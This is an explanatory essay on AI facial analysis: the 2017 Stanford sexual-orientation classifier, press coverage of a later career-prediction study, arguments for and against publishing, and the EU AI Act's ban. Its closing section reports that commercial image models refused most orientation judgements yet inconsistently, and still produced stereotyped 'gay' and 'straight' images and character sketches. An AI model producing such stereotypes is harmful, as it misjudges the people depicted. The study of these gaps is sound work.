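The Economist returned to the subject in November 2025 in Bartleby, its column on working life. *Face Value*, DBL Law's advice to employers, gives the headline as "Should facial analysis help determine whom companies hire?" That question is more cautious than the headline "What machines can tell from your face". The column also warned that "aggregate patterns do not tell you how an individual will perform" (quoted in Chandler, 2026, *Strategic CSR privacy*).

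Some accounts again went beyond what the study showed. DBL Law's lawyers described the people in it as "job-applicants (or perhaps MBA graduates)". They were graduates, and their pictures came from LinkedIn, not from job applications. Futurism's *Phun With Phrenology* called the LinkedIn portraits "facial scans", which again treats photographs as if they were faces. The headline *Study suggests AI can infer career trajectory from a single photo* is much like those of 2017, though the article includes Guenzel's plea to see the study in its proper context.

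Guenzel and colleagues changed their presentation more clearly than the press did. In the abstract that circulated in February 2025, they called the scores "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", then warned of ethical concerns. In the 2026 version, they instead say that the method offers new academic insights, and they warn about its growing use in industry screening.

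Some recent reporters have checked where a method came from, background that readers of the 2017 headlines rarely got. An article excerpted in Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim* traced the personality algorithm to Kachur and colleagues' 2020 paper and noted that critics had already listed that paper among about two dozen examples of "ML-laundered" work.

Other writers now assume that such software is unreliable. In McGill OSS's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, the writer photographed himself with a face-reading app, which labelled him a "bear" and compared him to Dwight Eisenhower. Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, reported that chatbots use arbitrary features to judge whether people are trustworthy, competent or likely to commit crimes. Few headline writers used the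 word "arbitrary" in 2017. "Predict" in Dolan's title is still the wrong verb, because a chatbot's opinion that someone looks like a criminal predicts nothing until somebody compares it with what that person did.

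## Does the privacy warning stand if the critics are right?

Kosinski and Wang say they published the 2017 study to warn gay people that ordinary photographs could expose them. Many critics think the classifier picked up glasses, make-up and lighting. If they are right, much of the warning still holds, but for fewer kinds of photograph. Some critics also think that publishing the study was itself harmful.

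### The case for publishing

In their Author Note, Kosinski and Wang write that the results disturbed them and that they thought for a long time about whether to release them. They decided that withholding the results would leave only the public uninformed, because companies and governments were already trying to read intimate traits from faces. Archives hold pictures of billions of people, and being exposed as gay can be deadly. According to Datta and colleagues, gay sex is a crime in 66 countries and punishable by death in six. Kosinski and Wang also say the study gave snoopers no advantage, since it used free software, public pictures and standard methods.

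Kosinski and Wang are right that the business of profiling people from their faces already existed. Stark and Hutson cite a Washington Post report on Faception, an Israeli company that claims to do this. The report appeared in May 2016, 16 months before the Stanford study. The labels Stark and Hutson list include "High IQ", "Pedophile" and "Terrorist", but not sexual orientation. Kosinski and Wang also cite patents, which show that somebody hoped to own a method, but not that it worked.

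They are less convincing when they say they gave snoopers no advantage. Although the method was ordinary, the result was new, and anyone who doubted such a project can learn from a published success that it is worth trying. The authors withheld the trained classifier and posted only altered face data, so Shah (2023) exaggerates in the other direction by saying the study produced tools that others can now use for "queer detection".

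The note cites a precedent for useful warnings. In 2013 Kosinski reported that Facebook "Likes" could reveal intimate traits, and within weeks Facebook stopped showing them publicly by default, though the timing doesn't prove that the paper was the cause. Facebook could also hide Likes by changing a setting, which isn't possible for faces. Kosinski and Wang concede that neither law nor technology is likely to guarantee privacy, and they put their hope in more tolerant societies. Greater tolerance would help enormously, but a gay man in a hostile country can't bring it about just because he has been warned.

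### The case against

The sociologist Greggor Mattson accused the researchers of "stunning tone-deafness" in their discussion of ethics, KQED reported. In a later comment under *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Mattson described raising the dangers and being told that the researchers were merely sounding the alarm. Mattson found this "rich" because queer artists and organisations, as well as the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, had already been studying the problem. Mattson also objected to researchers studying a minority they don't belong to "and then being patronizing about it".

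The Author Note gives this complaint some support. It says the ease of extracting sensitive traits "might be news to you" and to the community's leaders, but that companies and governments are well aware of it. The note mentions a dozen expert readers but describes no role for gay organisations in planning the study. Involving these organisations might have produced better advice for people at risk, though it wouldn't have changed the AUC.

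Stark and Hutson make a broader argument against "physiognomic AI", their term for using software to infer or rank people's bodies, protected status, character, abilities or future from their physical or behavioural characteristics. The definition covers voices and ways of walking as well as faces. They think the harm begins when people treat the practice as legitimate. If officials measured skulls with callipers to grade people's worth, having a supervisor check each measurement would not remove the harm, because it would still treat phrenology as a legitimate procedure that needed better management. A paper reporting 91% can have the same effect by moving the debate from whether anyone should judge people this way to how well it works.

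Kosinski and Wang made themselves more open to this charge than they had to. In *The Dark Past of Algorithms That Associate Appearance and Criminality*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Catherine Stinson notes that they gave privacy as their motive but also tied their results to the prenatal hormone theory. The Society Pages, a sociology site, objected that such "born this way" readings ignore how culture shapes bodies. The privacy warning needed only the finding that dating-site photographs can reveal orientation. Leaving out the hormone theory and the claim that physiognomists had been partly right would not have weakened it, and would have given less support to the old idea of a recognisable gay face.

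Andrews and colleagues connect bad science to harm more directly: "Wrong theories generate wrong interventions." Researchers who leave a theory unstated never have to defend it. Anyone who then builds a product on their work applies the theory unexamined and judges people by a false picture of them. Andrews and colleagues cite a study of lie detection in remote job interviews that reported high accuracy on just four participants. An honest candidate could lose a job because such a program wrongly labeled them a liar. Andrews and colleagues reasonably expect such work to cause harm, but that isn't evidence that the Stanford study led to any particular abuse.

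There is evidence that people act on software errors. Santo recounts that Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face-recognition error. That system was meant to identify a person, which software does much better than inferring traits, and the police still acted on a wrong answer. AI Now Institute's *Artificial intelligence experts issue urgent warning against facial scanning* says that reading a person's type appeals to companies and governments despite its highly questionable scientific basis.

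### Can a tool be both useless and dangerous?

Kosinski and Wang thought their critics contradicted themselves by calling the method both worthless and a threat. Whether those two claims conflict depends on what the threat is.

If a government arrested the hundred highest-scoring men in the earlier example of 1,000, 47 of them would be gay with an AUC of .91, compared with about seven if the scores were random. A hundred men would be jailed in either case, so a tool that doesn't work is also dangerous, although most of the men it harmed would be straight.

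If the classifier detects a style, as Mattson and others believe, the men at risk are those who fit the stereotype, including straight men. Gay men who don't fit it would mostly avoid that risk. This view is also consistent, and it allows for a real loss of privacy, because a style associated with being gay is some evidence that a man is gay.

Critics contradict themselves only if they say both that photographs contain no information about orientation and that software invades gay people's privacy by extracting it. People who call the study junk can still warn about false accusations, since even a random guess can ruin someone's life, but they can't consistently warn about exposure, because a random guess doesn't reveal anyone's orientation.

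Stark and Hutson avoid the contradiction because they attribute the harm to buyers' belief in systems that "do not and cannot work". But they also write that these technologies predict no better than random number generators. Two replications found this to be false for predicting sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Their case for a ban doesn't depend on that claim, because they also hold that judging people this way is unjust in principle. That argument is safer, since a ban justified only by inaccuracy would lose its justification if somebody built an accurate system.

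A critic can also reject both the study and the alarm. In *Your lallies look like darts, and you've got nanti carts*, Simpson, who thinks little of the study, mocks the fear in a "breathless" Washington Post article that gay people will be rounded up. This position is consistent, but it relies on a judgement about how governments behave, which AUC doesn't measure.

### If the signal comes from self-presentation

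Kosinski and Wang say that the threat may be no smaller even if grooming explains everything. The best support for this comes from Dawei Wang, who found that some signal survived when the pictures were masked or blurred. Dawei Wang concludes that earlier research underestimated the danger, because hiding the face does not completely remove the information. People may also keep habits such as wearing glasses in settings other than dating sites, including job interviews. Dawei Wang argues that governments and companies should be responsible for protecting people, who could otherwise protect themselves only by posting less, which would limit their freedom of expression.

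The principle is right, but the effect is small. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, with 7% of men gay and equal error rates, Wang's classifier would have a precision of about 11% using whole pictures, 9% with the central half covered, and 8% with only a thin frame showing, compared with 7% for picking men at random. Wang replies that the heaviest masking was meant to find the limits, and that a company with hundreds of pictures of each person could do much better. This is plausible, because the AUC for men rose to about .80 with five whole pictures. But covering a man's face still makes him harder to identify, and a guess about him is less dangerous if nobody knows who he is.

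If the critics are right, the warning may also apply to fewer kinds of photographs. Kosinski and Wang mention CCTV, government databases and photographs taken secretly with phones. People don't choose the lighting, angle or expression in CCTV footage, and they have little choice in a passport photograph. If the classifier depends on such choices, its success with dating profiles is weak evidence that it would work on those pictures. Beards, haircuts and glasses would still be visible, so some signal might remain, but neither the original study nor its replications tested this. A signal from bone structure would be a greater threat to privacy, because people would have it wherever they were photographed and couldn't change it.

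Self-presentation may also protect some of the people with the most to lose, since a classifier that relies on style would tend to miss gay men who are not out. Nobody has tested that either, and the protection would be unreliable because many people don't know which of their habits reveal their sexual orientation.

The evidence therefore supports a warning about photographs that people choose to post, but not yet about cameras in the street.

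### The European ban

Stark and Hutson wanted lawmakers to declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive in itself, so that regulators wouldn't have to fight over the accuracy of every product. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to a limited set of traits. Article 5 bans biometric categorisation systems that sort individual people, on the basis of their biometric data, to deduce or infer any of the following:

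- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The ban depends on what a system is for, so it applies whether or not the system works.

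The article exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images, and categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The Act's preamble gives the harmless example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, but the exemption's wording is broader. The definition of a categorisation system also excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it would not stop a study like the Stanford one, although data protection law might.

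Criminality, autism, intelligence and personality are not on the list. The Act separately bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The biometric ban does not cover software that scores job applicants' personalities from their portraits unless it also infers a listed trait, though the Act's rules for high-risk systems cover recruitment.

The 2021 draft that Stark and Hutson welcomed defined biometric categorisation but did not ban it. That June, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a ban on sorting people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. The final Act includes part of what they asked for. Its ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Wang's findings point to a possible gap, because a program that guessed sexual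 orientation from the brightness of a background might fall outside the ban. As a European law, the Act also does not restrain the governments that Kosinski and Wang were most worried about.

### Image models that refuse to guess

AI companies have set their own limits. Datta and colleagues tested two commercial models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, mainly in December 2025 and January 2026. They had 1,002 AI-generated faces and used 150 of them for the first two tasks and all of them for the third. In the third task, they made eight requests per face, each combining one of four ethnic labels with "gay" or "straight".

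| Task | Google model refused | OpenAI model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether one person is gay or straight | Consistently | Consistently |
| Say which of two people is more likely to be gay | 92% | 91% |
| Alter a face to look, for example, "Asian and gay" | 0.06% | 24% |

The last row combines three collections of faces and counts requests that the models still refused after five tries. The OpenAI model's refusal rate ranged from 17% to 30% across the collections. It refused "gay" requests more often than "straight" ones, and sometimes refused a request on one try and granted it on another. When the researchers repeated the test on photographs of 100 real people, OpenAI's model refused about as often (21.25%), and Google's refused more often, but still rarely (2.75%).

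The models' written answers did not claim that orientation is visible, but the pictures they generated showed visible differences. Classifiers could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, and accuracy was still about 85% when the researchers cropped the pictures to the face. Skin and hair contributed most, and hair mattered much more in the women's pictures than in the men's.

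These figures measure the models' stereotypes, and would be just as high if no gay person had ever looked like the pictures. The same artificial face could appear in both groups, once in each style, so any consistent difference had to come from the editing. OpenAI's model refused requests unevenly, which might have left its two groups with different ethnic mixes, but Google's model refused only five of 8,016 requests and the result was much the same.

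In a similar test with criminal records, classifiers initially separated OpenAI's "criminal" and "innocent" pictures with about 97% accuracy, but they had a shortcut because the model had been adding police placards and mugshot backgrounds. After the researchers told both models not to add these, accuracy ranged from 71% to 87%, depending on the model and the wording.

The stereotypes also carried over from pictures into text. Datta and colleagues gave the models altered faces without saying how they had been altered and asked for short character sketches. The sketches mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" versions, and sports such as soccer more often for the "straight" ones. Refusing to answer "is this person gay?" doesn't prevent this, because the prompts didn't ask about sexual orientation.
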